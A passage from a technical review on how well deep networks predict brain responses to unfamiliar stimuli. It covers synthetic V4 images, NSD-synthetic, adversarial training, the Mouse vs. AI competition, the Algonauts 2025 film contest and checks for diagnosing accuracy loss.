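Only the last change, training with Momentum Contrast (MoCo), would have gone unnoticed without the synthetic images. MoCo trains a network without labels to match two altered versions of a photograph to each other rather than to other photographs. It also raised the scores of an 18-layer and a 101-layer network on these images. Three other methods that need no labels brought no comparable gain.

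The larger collections included 400 million captioned pictures and 3.5 billion Instagram images, compared with about 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet. More training images therefore didn't give better predictions in either test. The training tasks also differed between collections, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of the images themselves.

Models with similar scores can make very different predictions. Ren and Bashivan picked models whose scores at a site were within 2% of each other, correlated their predictions image by image, and found that the correlations varied widely. The ranking of two such models can reverse if a new test set has more of the images on which they disagree.

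### Whether the synthetic images favour some networks

The synthetic images came from an earlier experiment, in which researchers built models of the same V4 sites from AlexNet, an early object-recognition network. A program altered each image until the AlexNet-based model predicted a strong response at one site. For some images, the program was also meant to keep the predicted responses at the other sites low. AlexNet is also one of the 38 networks in the comparison.

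This probably puts AlexNet at a disadvantage. A program that searches for the highest predicted response will tend to find images for which the prediction is too high, and networks that share AlexNet's errors will overpredict on the same images. Networks with different errors will score better by comparison. These may include adversarially trained networks, which respond less to the fine patterns that cause errors in ordinary networks. Part of their advantage could therefore come from how the images were made.

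The bias could also favour models related to AlexNet. The images are built from features that AlexNet represents, so they leave out any pattern that drives V4 neurons but that AlexNet can't detect. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, some networks that can't generate images to drive a neuron can still predict which images from other networks will drive it. A model could therefore score well on AlexNet's images but still describe the neuron's preferences poorly.

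This objection applies less to the general fall in accuracy than to the ranking, because the fall appeared in many networks, including some with very different designs. But the size of the fall depends on how the images were made. It was smaller in one of the three monkeys, whose synthetic patterns often covered less of the picture, though that monkey's neurons also responded to places further from the centre of gaze. A fairer ranking would use images generated from several networks and score each network only on images from the others.

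### Object recognition and neural prediction

Engineers test how well a network generalises by having it name objects in unusual pictures. These tests need no neural recordings, so it would be convenient if the networks that do well on them also accurately predicted neural responses to unfamiliar stimuli.

Ren and Bashivan tested whether recognition accuracy was related to neural prediction in the 33 networks that could name objects. They measured recognition accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and four harder sets: paintings and other renditions, sketches, photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects. They found no significant correlation between accuracy on any of the five sets and how well the networks predicted neural responses to either natural or synthetic images. The drop in recognition accuracy didn't predict the drop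 in neural prediction either.

The null result doesn't rule out a moderate relation, because with 33 networks a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level. For synthetic images, ordinary ImageNet accuracy showed a positive trend that was close to significant (p = 0.07).

A network is adversarially robust if it still names the object in a photograph correctly after a program has made tiny changes meant to mislead it. In adversarial training, the network learns from such altered photographs. Robustness was correlated with how well networks predicted neural responses to natural images, but not to synthetic ones. However, the five networks that best predicted responses to synthetic images had all received adversarial training.

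Only 12 of the 38 networks are listed as adversarially trained. If the ranking were random, the chance that they would fill the top five places is about 1 in 630. The true odds are less extreme because the 12 are all variants of one network, ResNet-50, and so aren't independent. The likely reason robustness didn't correlate with neural prediction is that the relation rises and then falls, which a correlation doesn't capture. Prediction was best after training against changes of intermediate size and worse when the changes were larger, so the most robust networks were not the best predictors.

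### NSD-synthetic

Gifford and colleagues avoided the AlexNet problem by designing their images without any network. Their dataset, NSD-synthetic, has 284 images in eight classes.

| Class | Images |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white noise | 16 |
| Natural scenes | 8 |
| The same kind of scene upside down, in pure black and white, or as a line drawing | 12 |
| Scenes with reduced contrast | 16 |
| Scenes scrambled to different degrees | 16 |
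| Single words at five positions | 40 |
| Spiral gratings | 112 |
| Coloured noise | 64 |

The classes differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are. Eight images are ordinary scenes, while the outermost words lie outside the part of the visual field that the natural scenes covered. A model fitted only to the natural scenes could not have learned how the brain responds to stimuli there.

Gifford and colleagues checked that the brain responses had also changed. They took 744 single responses from the synthetic session and from each of two natural-scene sessions, and used multidimensional scaling to place them on one plane. The two natural-scene sessions overlapped, while the synthetic session formed its own cluster, so an ordinary change of session doesn't explain the difference.

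The synthetic session also differed from both natural-scene sessions in its tasks and timing. But the few natural scenes shown in it, under the new tasks and timing, evoked responses closer to the ordinary ones than the session's other images did. This suggests that the images account for much of the separation.

The researchers built models from four networks, all trained on ImageNet. They pooled the features from the main layers of each network, compressed them to 250 numbers per image and fitted a linear regression to each person's responses to 9,000 scenes. The natural and synthetic tests each had 284 images. The differences below are in percentage points of explainable variance, measured at the place on the brain's surface where the two models being compared differed most.

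| Networks compared | Better on natural scenes | Largest difference | Better on synthetic images | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and a vision transformer | AlexNet in lower areas, transformer in higher areas | 10 | Transformer in both | 25 |
| ResNet-50 and MoCo | MoCo in lower areas, ResNet-50 in higher areas | 5 | MoCo in both | 10 |

The order reversed in two of the four cases. AlexNet lost its lead in lower areas, and ResNet-50 lost its lead in higher areas. In the other two cases, the same network ranked first on both tests.

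The largest difference on a map is a poor summary because noise will make some point stand out. Most of the 284 synthetic images come in groups of four near-copies, so they amount to 71 distinct kinds. This gives chance more influence on their scores and is likely to make the largest difference higher. Chance is a less convincing explanation for why the same network did better in both lower and higher areas. The differences also persisted when the researchers used separate natural-scene sessions for training and testing, and when they built models from single layers.

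Each comparison pools all eight classes, so a network can score higher than another without doing well within each class. The transformer, for example, predicted 40.18% of the explainable variance for the altered scenes but only 13.37% for the spiral gratings.

### What might explain MoCo's advantage

AlexNet and the vision transformer differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show why the transformer succeeded. The other pair is more informative because both networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with labels and the other with MoCo.

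MoCo's advantage on unfamiliar images is also the best replicated result here. It appears in spike recordings from macaque V4 and in human fMRI, with two unrelated sets of synthetic images. In both studies, MoCo had no general advantage on natural images.

Gifford and colleagues suggest that MoCo benefits from its training images, which include greyscale and blurred versions of the photographs. These look more like the synthetic images than ordinary colour photographs do. If so, the synthetic images are less unfamiliar to MoCo, and its features may be no closer to the brain's in general. This explanation is probably incomplete, because SimCLR, another method that learns without labels, also trains on greyscale and blurred versions but didn't produce a comparable gain in Ren and Bashivan's study.

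The result comes from only one network trained without labels, so it doesn't support a claim about all such networks. The 2025 preprint by Gifford and colleagues concluded that these networks as a group were more robust models of visual cortex. The version published in February 2026 limits the claim to the network tested and calls for a larger comparison.

### Weak signals in higher visual areas

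The recordings from the synthetic session were good overall. The image accounted for roughly 36% to 80% of the variance in single responses across visual cortex, compared with 20% to 60% for the natural scenes. The signal was strongest in early areas and weaker in higher ones, which respond mainly to objects, scenes and words, and so respond little to noise and gratings.

This affects the two reversals differently. AlexNet lost its lead in lower areas, where the data are best, while ResNet-50 lost its lead in higher areas. There, the maps leave out many points whose noise ceilings are too low, and a few classes, such as words and scenes, probably supply most of the signal. Gifford and colleagues likewise consider their dataset most reliable for testing models of lower areas.

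A third comparison concerns those lower areas. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) asked whether accurate predictions require a hierarchy in which each area builds on the one before, as textbooks usually describe. They trained two networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4. One predicted all four areas through a single series of layers, while the other had a separate branch for each area.

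Gifford and colleagues report that the models without a hierarchy predicted responses to the synthetic images best, and that the difference was much smaller on natural scenes. St-Yves and colleagues concluded that the four areas may serve diverse and independent functions. The results on synthetic images make this conclusion more credible than results on natural scenes alone would, but they don't prove it. A separate branch can adapt freely to its own area, so it may predict better even if the real areas pass information along a hierarchy.

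### The 2026 study of 70 networks

*Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) re-examines whether robust object recognition goes with better models of the brain. It compares 70 networks trained on ImageNet and calculates each one's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on unusual pictures exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict.

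They compared networks with human fMRI responses using representational similarity, which needs no readout. This involves listing how similar the brain's responses are for every pair of images, making the same list for the network, and correlating the two lists. This similarity was related to effective robustness to texture changes as follows.

| Brain areas | Responses to natural images | Responses to synthetic images |
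|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Related | Related |
| V4 and the inferior temporal cortex | Not related | Related |

This seems to contradict Ren and Bashivan, who found no link between recognition and neural prediction in V4 even for synthetic images. The discrepancy most likely comes from how robustness was measured. Twelve of their 33 networks were adversarially trained. Such networks can rank low on raw accuracy but high on effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues found with video frames. These networks predicted V4 responses well, so the choice of measure could determine whether a correlation appears.

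Other differences between the studies could contribute. A fitted readout can ignore a network's irrelevant features, whereas representational similarity counts all of them, so networks that look alike with a fitted readout may differ in representational similarity. A correlation must reach about 0.24 to be significant with 70 networks, but about 0.34 with 33. The studies also used different species, recording methods and synthetic images.

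Some of the positive results may be due to chance. Choksi and colleagues tested several sets of unusual pictures against four brain areas and two kinds of stimulus, and with that many correlations, a few would pass the usual significance threshold by luck. The result for early areas is less likely to be a fluke because it appeared with both kinds of stimulus. The result for higher areas depends only on synthetic images and, if the responses came from NSD-synthetic, on the weakest signals in that dataset.

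Researchers could test the main explanation without new recordings by calculating effective robustness for the 33 networks in Ren and Bashivan's data and correlating it with the neural scores. If the correlation is still near zero, the difference must come from the brain data or from how the two studies compared networks with brains.

Even a firm link would be a weak basis for choosing a model. Both studies relate how well a network names objects to how well it matches the brain, but a network could be unusually good at recognising sketches and still poorly predict a particular neuron's response to gratings.

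### Adversarial training in other experiments

Prince and colleagues showed that two models performed about equally on familiar images, then tested them on unfamiliar ones. One model was based on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on an adversarially trained version. The researchers fitted both to responses to 800 photographs, recorded at sites in the face-selective patches of the inferior temporal cortex, and chose the five most reliable sites.

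For each model and site, a program altered ten photographs in 11 steps that the model predicted would lower or raise the neuron's response by equal amounts. The monkey saw the images the next day. If the model correctly captured what the neuron responds to, the neuron's firing should have changed as predicted at each step.

| | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
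| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

These are average correlations between intended and recorded responses. The standard model mostly altered textures such as hair and fur, while the adversarially trained one altered the contours of faces.

Each model was tested on its own images here, so the standard model may have had the harder test. A second experiment removed this problem by testing both models on the same images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the responses. Such images are a fair test of which model is right when two make conflicting predictions. The evidence covers only two networks and five sites in each animal.

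The advantage extends from vision to hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) report in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* that adversarially robust networks predict responses better across the whole human auditory cortex. They also used stimuli about which models disagree.

Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training improves predictions for familiar images. Ren and Bashivan found that it did at nearly all V4 sites. In human fMRI, however, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that it made models more robust but less accurate. The strength of the training might explain the difference, since Ren and Bashivan's gains shrank when the training used larger perturbations. An adversarially trained network could therefore rank above, level with or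 below its standard version on an in-distribution test, whereas it mostly ranks higher on tests with unfamiliar stimuli.

*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* proposes using sensitivity to tiny image changes as a separate score for models. Its models of high-level visual areas all predicted responses to new photographs well, but their predictions often changed dramatically after alterations too small for people to see. The models differed more in this sensitivity (normalised variance 0.025) than in prediction accuracy (0.002).

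A wider spread makes models easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that the resulting order is right. The score relies on the assumption that the brain's response hardly changes when a person can't see the alteration. This is plausible, but only recordings of the brain's responses to the altered images could confirm that the less sensitive models are better models of the brain.

### Mouse vs. AI

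*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that compared how robust networks were with how well they predicted neural activity. Mice on a treadmill steered towards a target in a virtual landscape, and entrants used reinforcement learning to train networks to do the same task from the same view.

The robustness track measured how often a network reached the target within five seconds. Entrants could train in normal conditions and in fog, and the organisers tested the networks in those conditions and under three hidden visual changes. Half the score was the average success rate across conditions, and half was the success rate in the worst one. For the neural track, the organisers showed each frozen network what the mice had seen and fitted a linear readout from the network to the mice's neural activity. They withheld nine sessions with more than 50,000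 neurons for this test. Entrants could not train on neural data.

Neither track tests neural predictions on unfamiliar stimuli. The first measures behaviour under unfamiliar conditions, and the second fits its readout to the mouse recordings themselves. The competition is closer to Choksi and colleagues' question of whether systems that cope better with unusual images are also more like the brain.

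Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) won both tracks with two very different networks, described in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*. A network with two convolutional layers won the robustness track, and one with 16 layers and 17.8 million parameters won the neural track. The paper also gives robustness scores for designs the team tried during development.

| Network | Robustness score |
|---|---|
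| Two layers, gating and normalised input | 95.4% |
| Two layers and gating | 91.8% |
| Two layers | 91.6% |
| Four-layer residual network | 87.7% |
| 24-layer residual network | 66.0% |
| Four-layer residual network trained on altered images | 59.8% |

Pham and colleagues conclude that simple networks are more robust and deep ones predict neural responses better. Their table supports the claim about robustness only for their own training procedure. The 24-layer network also did much worse on the half of the score that isn't about the hardest case (81%, against 97% for the winner), so it may not have learned the task properly. Normalising the input added 3.6 points to the two-layer network's score, but this step specifically offsets changes in overall brightness and has little to do with depth.

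Two winners are too few to show a trade-off between the tracks. The organisers would have to score many networks on both tracks and check whether those that navigate more robustly predict neurons worse. Such a result wouldn't conflict with Ren and Bashivan's finding that deeper networks predict V4 better on natural and synthetic images, because a network can navigate well while discarding details that neurons respond to.

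### How far the order changes

A network that predicts responses to familiar stimuli much better than another will probably also do so for unfamiliar stimuli, as Ren and Bashivan's 38 networks and the Sensorium entries suggest. The ranking is unreliable among models with similar in-distribution scores, a group that now includes many of the best models.

More than one experiment supports each of two differences between models that familiar stimuli hide or reverse. On unfamiliar stimuli, MoCo does better than labelled training, and adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones. In both comparisons, the networks share an architecture and differ only in training. The evidence that vision transformers do better than AlexNet is weaker, since it comes from one dataset and one network of each kind.

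An unfamiliar test can also be too hard to rank models. For example, *Brittle Brain Encoding* (2025) used models to predict fMRI responses in people playing Super Mario Bros. All the models performed similarly on the levels used for training, and none generalised to new levels. The fall in accuracy was generally larger than the differences between models. When every score is close to zero, the order is mostly noise, so a milder shift would be more informative.

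It is unclear whether some networks are better on unfamiliar stimuli in general or whether the ranking depends on the set of stimuli. The changing ranks that Madan and colleagues found suggest that it depends on the set, while MoCo's success on two unrelated sets suggests that at least some advantages carry over. Running Ren and Bashivan's 38 networks on NSD-synthetic would be an easy way to find out, because both sets of recordings are already public.

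## Predicting brain responses to unfamiliar kinds of film

The main test on unfamiliar kinds of film is the fMRI contest in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*. Four people each spent almost 80 hours watching films and television with sound in a 3-tesla scanner, which recorded the whole brain every 1.49 seconds. The organisers averaged the signal within 1,000 parcels (patches of cortex), so a model had to predict 1,000 time courses per person.

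### The training material and the six test films

Teams trained their models on 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends* (seasons 1 to 6) and 10 hours from *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the BBC nature documentary *Life*. They also received transcripts with each word time-stamped. The in-distribution test was season 7 of *Friends* (10 hours). For the out-of-distribution test, the four people watched two hours of other material. *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (2025), an overview from the project that made the recordings, calls this material a "secret dataset" acquired for the contest.

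| Test film | Genre and visual style | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| *Pulp Fiction* | Live-action crime film | English |
| *Princess Mononoke* | Japanese animated fantasy | Probably dubbed into English |
| *Passe-partout* | Children's television from Quebec | French |
| *World of Tomorrow* | Science-fiction cartoon with stick figures | English |
| *Planet Earth* | Nature documentary | English narration |
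| *The Pawnshop* | Black-and-white Charlie Chaplin comedy | None |

Some of these films are much less familiar than others. *Pulp Fiction* resembles the feature films in the training set, and *Planet Earth* resembles *Life*. The films were also not necessarily new to the pretrained networks that teams used, because the rules allowed networks trained on any data except brain responses to the test material. A large language model has almost certainly processed descriptions of *Pulp Fiction*, and *VIBE* gave its language model a one-line description of each clip that usually named the film.

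### Withholding the responses

The contest had two phases. For six months, teams could submit as many predictions of brain responses to *Friends* season 7 as they liked. The organisers then revealed the six unfamiliar films and gave teams one week and ten submissions to predict the responses to them. Only this second phase decided the winners.

The scoring program correlated the predicted and recorded time courses for each parcel, film and person. It averaged these correlations over parcels, then films, then people, without correcting for noise.

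Sensorium hid the scores on its final test until submissions closed, but the Algonauts leaderboard showed teams their scores on the deciding films after every submission, with a separate score for each film and person. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MedARC team could exploit this by combining its best past predictions for each film and person into one entry. The combined entry scored 0.2105, up from 0.2085, but the team finished it too late to submit. The rules allowed this method, but the researchers concede that it partly defeats the aim of finding one model that generalises.

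### The leading entries

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe the winning model, from Meta. VIBE came second. Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf (2025), in *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)*, describe the third-placed entry, and MedARC came fourth.

| Entry | Method of combining features over time | Models averaged for each parcel | Score on unfamiliar films |
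|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | Transformer | 1,000, weighted | 0.2146 |
| VIBE | Transformer | 20 | 0.2096 |
| Eren and colleagues | Recurrent networks | 100 | 0.2094 |
| MedARC | Convolution | 5, chosen from 49 | 0.2085 |
| Organisers' baseline | Linear regression | 1 | 0.0895 |

On *Friends* season 7, VIBE won with 0.3198 and TRIBE scored 0.3195. Their generalisation ratios were 0.66 and 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the baseline. As in Sensorium, the absolute gain over the baseline was about the same on both tests. For VIBE, it was 0.117 on *Friends* and 0.120 on the unfamiliar films.

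Scores varied much more between people than between teams. TRIBE scored 0.238 for one person and 0.172 for another, while only 0.006 separated first place from fourth. TRIBE beat VIBE on all four people, but for one of them the margin was just 0.0002, and Eren and colleagues beat both. With four viewers who all watched the same material, the order from second to fourth place could easily be different in another group. After the contest, VIBE's team fixed some minor bugs and reached 0.2125.

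### Combining pictures, sound and words

Scotti and Tripathy (2025), two members of MedARC, report in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that none of the leading teams trained its own feature extractor. These teams all used pretrained networks for video, audio and text.

TRIBE first aligns its text, audio and video features in time, with two vectors per second for each. The text features come from a language model that receives each word with the 1,024 words before it. The audio features come from a speech network, and the video features from a network that processes the preceding four seconds. A linear layer shortens each vector to 1,024 numbers, and the model joins the three into one vector of 3,072. A transformer then combines these vectors over a window of about two and a half minutes, and a separate linear layer for each person produces the 1,000 predicted responses.

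During training, d'Ascoli and colleagues randomly replaced some of the inputs with zeros, a technique they call modality dropout. This trains the model to work without one kind of input, which is useful for a film with no speech.

The other teams combined the features differently. VIBE used one transformer to mix the features at each moment and another to relate the moments. Eren and colleagues gave each kind of feature its own recurrent network, averaged the outputs and passed them to a second recurrent network. MedARC filtered each series of features over time, added the results and applied a linear layer.

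Text, audio and video features all contribute to TRIBE's predictions. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model on one kind of feature alone and tested it on held-out recordings from the training material, it scored 0.22 with text, 0.24 with audio and 0.25 with video. It scored 0.30 with text and video together, and 0.31 with all three.

TRIBE's score on the same recordings fell from 0.31 to 0.23 without its transformer, but MedARC's model, which has no transformer, came within 0.006 of TRIBE on the unfamiliar films. The MedARC model's score on *Friends* season 6 fell from 0.304 to 0.200 when the team removed its temporal filters. Combining information over time probably matters much more than the type of network that does it.

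MedARC also compared individual feature sets on familiar and unfamiliar material, using models that had not been trained on *Life*. On *Friends*, a video network (V-JEPA 2) and a language model (Llama 3.2) scored about the same, at 0.229 and 0.230. On *Life*, the�language model scored higher than the video network, at 0.134 compared with 0.101, a difference that testing only on *Friends* would have missed.

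### What ensembling added

Averaging several models helps because their errors partly cancel. It raised VIBE's score by 0.011 to 0.012 on *Friends*. On the unfamiliar films, MedARC's averaged model scored 0.011 higher than the single model that had done best on its validation films, but only about 0.006 higher than its default model. In Eren and colleagues' tests, which held out each training film in turn, averaging raised the score by less, from 0.265 to 0.270.

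These gains are about as large as the 0.009 gap between first and fifth place, so Scotti and Tripathy conclude that ensembling decided the ranking. They think TRIBE won because, for each parcel, it gave more weight to the models that did best there on validation data. But *VIBE* reports that none of the weighted averages tested beat a plain one, so TRIBE's advantage may have come from its features or from the number and variety of its models.

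The choice of validation films also affected the ensemble's score. When MedARC chose its models by their scores on *Life* alone, the ensemble reached 0.2039 on the unfamiliar films. Choosing from the same candidates by their scores on *Life* and *The Bourne Supremacy* together gave 0.2085, a difference that would have moved the team by at least one place in the ranking.

### The films predicted worst

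The scores for TRIBE show how much the six films differ.

| Film | Mean score | Ratio to *Friends* season 7 | Lowest and highest score for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.260 | 0.82 | 0.243–0.277 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.245 | 0.77 | 0.162–0.285 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.232 | 0.73 | 0.157–0.276 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.192 | 0.60 | 0.161–0.221 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.189 | 0.59 | 0.148–0.233 |
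| *The Pawnshop* | 0.169 | 0.53 | 0.113–0.225 |

Unsurprisingly, the film most like the training material came first and the silent one last. The order in between is harder to explain. *Planet Earth* came fifth, although it is in colour and in English and the training set included a similar documentary. *Princess Mononoke* and *World of Tomorrow* are both animated, but their scores are far apart. French speech lowered scores surprisingly little, perhaps because the other features still worked. VIBE's team added features from a multilingual language model for *Passe-partout* because the training material contained no French.

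Torrico Villanueva and colleagues found that *Life* was also harder to predict than *Friends* or *Hidden Figures*, and pointed out that *Life* has no human characters or storyline. That might explain the low score for *Planet Earth* as well, but people may also respond less consistently to documentaries. D'Ascoli and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling from *Life* and *Hidden Figures*, the only training films participants saw twice, so it doesn't show whether responses to *Planet Earth* or *The Pawnshop* are noisier than responses to the other films. Relative to the ceiling, TRIBE's average correlation was 0.54. The paper describes this as 54% of the explainable variance, but squaring the correlation gives about 29%.

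Which film produces the least predictable responses also depends on the viewer. Of the four viewers, the one whose responses to *Planet Earth* were least predictable had the most predictable responses to *The Pawnshop*.

MedARC ran something close to an experiment on the missing speech in *The Pawnshop*. The team first gave its language model a dummy transcript containing only time stamps, and the average score was 0.175. A model without the language features scored 0.180, doing better for two people and slightly worse for the other two. That model was also trained without *Life*, so the language features may not have caused the difference. Both versions beat TRIBE on this film.

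### The brain regions predicted worst

TRIBE predicted auditory and language areas best, and came close to the noise ceiling there. Eren and colleagues' model was least accurate in the prefrontal cortex. They suspected that their language features covered too little of the story, but adding the transcript of the previous episode helped only slightly.

VIBE's weak regions on *Friends* included the temporal pole, the limbic areas and the intraparietal sulcus, which helps direct attention. On the unfamiliar films, its correlations fell substantially in frontal and inferior temporal regions. Poor prediction on other films is better evidence of a failure to generalise when the model predicts the same region well on *Friends*, because limbic areas have a weak fMRI signal whatever the film. Activity in the frontal regions could also reflect each viewer's memories and interpretation of the story,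 which no model can work out from the film alone.

Visual areas pose a different problem because TRIBE averages its video features over the whole picture to save memory, which discards the position of everything on the screen. Neurons in early visual areas respond to stimuli at particular positions, so d'Ascoli and colleagues expected the averaging to lower TRIBE's scores there. VIBE instead kept a coarse three-by-three grid of positions.

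### Why a low score is hard to explain

Films of different genres differ in many properties at once, so comparing six films can't separate the effects of those properties, even if the films' scores are exact. An experimenter could separate them better by showing altered versions of one film to different viewers, such as the same scene in colour and in black and white, or with and without its soundtrack.

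Eye movements add another difficulty. Viewers tend to look at the same place during close-ups and fast cuts, but their gaze varies more when the shot is a wide landscape. A model that receives only the film could therefore do worse on a documentary with many such shots because viewers looked at different things. Recording gaze and using it as an input, as the Sensorium organisers did with mice, would help to test this.

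Slow drift in the fMRI signal can have the opposite effect and make a model look better than it is. The signal drifts over minutes, partly because of the scanner. If it tends to drift the same way in every recording, a model can learn to predict the drift from the time since the recording began, whatever is on the screen. This also improves its predictions for unfamiliar films, so it raises the generalisation ratio as well as the score.

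d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) report in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, their paper on the second version of TRIBE, that this happened in two other datasets. Their model has a long time window and could use the drift to raise its score in areas that are otherwise hard to predict. Removing slow trends from the recordings, which the Algonauts organisers had not done, lowered the scores significantly.

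Nobody seems to have measured how much drift affected the contest, but even a small amount could matter. TRIBE's winning correlation of 0.2146 corresponds to less than 5% of the variance in a typical parcel. If drift made up 2% of the variance, a model that predicted the drift perfectly and nothing else would score $\sqrt{0.02}=0.14$, about two thirds of the winning score. MedARC's model did best with filters 67 seconds long, much longer than the lag of the blood signal. The extra length may help the model capture the story, but it would also help it track drift.

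Several controls are available:

- Removing slow trends before training and scoring, as in the second version of TRIBE, is the most direct remedy for drift. It may also remove real responses that build up over minutes, such as those to a change of mood.
- A researcher can correlate the predictions for one film with the responses to another of the same length. Any correlation above zero can't come from the content of the film, unless the two films happen to share a structure.
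- The responses of other viewers show how much of the activity is predictable at all. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues predicted each person's responses to *Life* from those of the other three, and this beat their film-based model across the brain. The gap was largest in the dorsal attention network, which helps to direct the eyes, so shared eye movements may be part of what the film features miss. Other viewers may share the drift too, so this control works best after removing slow trends.
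- *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) divides its scores by a similar prediction from other viewers. It also trains and tests on separate films, so that a model can't use timing relationships from the training data.

### Successors in 2026

The second version of TRIBE replaces the 1,000 parcels with 20,484 points on the cortex and adds areas beneath it. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it on 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people, who watched films, short clips or silent videos, or listened to podcasts. They tested it on 695 other people from four datasets. Two datasets use films, and two use only speech (a collection of spoken stories and a reading of *The Little Prince*).

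To predict responses for people it has no data from, the model needs an output layer that isn't specific to any one person. The researchers trained one by occasionally bypassing the layers for individual people. They then correlated its predictions with the average response of each new group, and correlated each member's own recording with the same average. In all four datasets, the model's predictions correlated more strongly with the group average than most members' recordings did. The highest correlation was almost 0.4, in a film dataset with 176 viewers, about twice that of the median viewer.

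This result is weaker than it sounds, because one person's recording contains a lot of noise and a model's prediction contains none. If the unshared part of each recording is independent between viewers, a median correlation of 0.2 means the average over 176 people is mostly signal. A perfect model would then reach a correlation above 0.9.

The model did even better after the researchers briefly retrained it on half of each new person's data, at most an hour's worth. Its scores were then two to four times those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. But the other half of a person's data often comes from the same film or story, so this is better evidence that the model can adapt to a new person than that it can handle unfamiliar material.

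This model trained on podcasts, so speech without pictures isn't new to it either. But the *Little Prince* recordings come from a multilingual collection, so scoring each language separately would test the effect of an unfamiliar language far better than *Passe-partout* can. The new model still averages its video features over the whole picture. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the model's original evaluation didn't test whether it reproduces the map of visual positions in early visual cortex.

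Other successors use the Algonauts recordings. *MultiFlow* (2026) attributes the weak results on unfamiliar films partly to training with squared error, which leads a model to predict one average response. Its model instead generates a range of possible responses. This could better account for the variation between viewings, but it is less clear why it would help with new films. The correct average is the best single prediction for any film, so a model that fails on a new film must be predicting the wrong average, and generating a range of responses around that average would not correct it.

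*Improving Multimodal Brain Encoding Model with Dynamic Subject-awareness Routing* (2025) compares ways of adapting neural response models to each person, but tests them on a held-out tenth of the training material. The gains it reports may not carry over to unfamiliar films.

Two further studies use short clips or images, which avoids much of the problem with drift because each clip or image yields a single response. *NEvo* (2026) trains models on videos of social interactions and tests them on BOLD Moments, a dataset of three-second clips of everyday events. The two datasets differ in more than their content, so the test does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar content.

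*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) controls the content more tightly by removing a whole concept, such as animals, from the training images. To score a model, the researchers use a decoder to convert its predicted brain responses back into images, and the decoder's own training included the missing concept. A low score could therefore come from either the decoder or the model. Correlating the predictions directly with recorded responses would help to tell which.

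## Finding the cause of a fall in accuracy

A low score on unfamiliar stimuli can have several causes. The recording may be noisier than the training data or come from different experimental conditions. The model may lack a feature or give its features the wrong weights. The neuron may respond to these stimuli by a different rule. The table lists a sign and a control for each cause, ordered roughly from the easiest check to the hardest.

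| Cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier responses | The raw score falls, but the score relative to the noise ceiling doesn't | Estimate a ceiling for each test set |
| A different session, task or timing | The score also falls on familiar stimuli shown under the new conditions | Mix familiar stimuli into the new session |
| A readout fitted on too narrow a range | A single readout, refitted to both kinds of stimulus, predicts both well | Freeze the core and refit the readout |
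| Features missing from the core | No readout predicts the unfamiliar responses, even with plenty of data | Refit on more stimuli, then try other layers or networks |
| A neuron that changes its response rule | The same stimulus evokes different responses depending on what came before it | Show a shared probe stimulus among both kinds |

Several causes can act together, so a researcher who finds one should still work out how much of the drop it explains.

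### Checks on the recording

The noise ceiling has to be estimated from responses to the unfamiliar stimuli themselves. Researchers developed early models of the retina's variable responses mainly for artificial stimuli. According to *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*, results from those models don't carry over directly to natural scenes, because noise in the retina depends on the stimulus.

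Gifford and colleagues plotted the explained variance at each point on the cortex against the noise ceiling there to check whether noise explained their models' loss of accuracy. It did not, because explained variance relative to the ceiling was consistently lower for synthetic images than for natural scenes. Researchers can also check at this stage whether the responses cover a narrower range.

Some stimuli are harder to predict than others, even for a model trained on them. *Context Matters* reports that in macaque V1, the stimulus alone could account for a median of 10% of the variation in spiking for gratings, 7% for moving bars and only 3% for natural scenes. If a model fitted to gratings scored 10% on gratings and 3% on natural scenes, it would have done as well on the scenes as a model fitted to them.

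The useful comparison is therefore with a native model, which has the same design but learns from the unfamiliar stimuli. If its score on them is $s_{\text{nat}}$, the drop splits into two parts:

$$s_{\text{in}}-s_{\text{out}}=(s_{\text{in}}-s_{\text{nat}})+(s_{\text{nat}}-s_{\text{out}})$$

The first bracketed term measures how much harder the unfamiliar stimuli are for this kind of model. The second measures how much accuracy the model loses because it was trained on a different kind of stimulus, and only this loss is a failure to generalise.

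### Checks on the session, task and timing

In MacaqueITBench, the monkeys saw the training and test images in random order within one session, but the scores of Madan and colleagues' models still fell to as little as 20% of their in-distribution level. Neither a change of session nor slow adaptation to a long run of unusual images can explain this fall.

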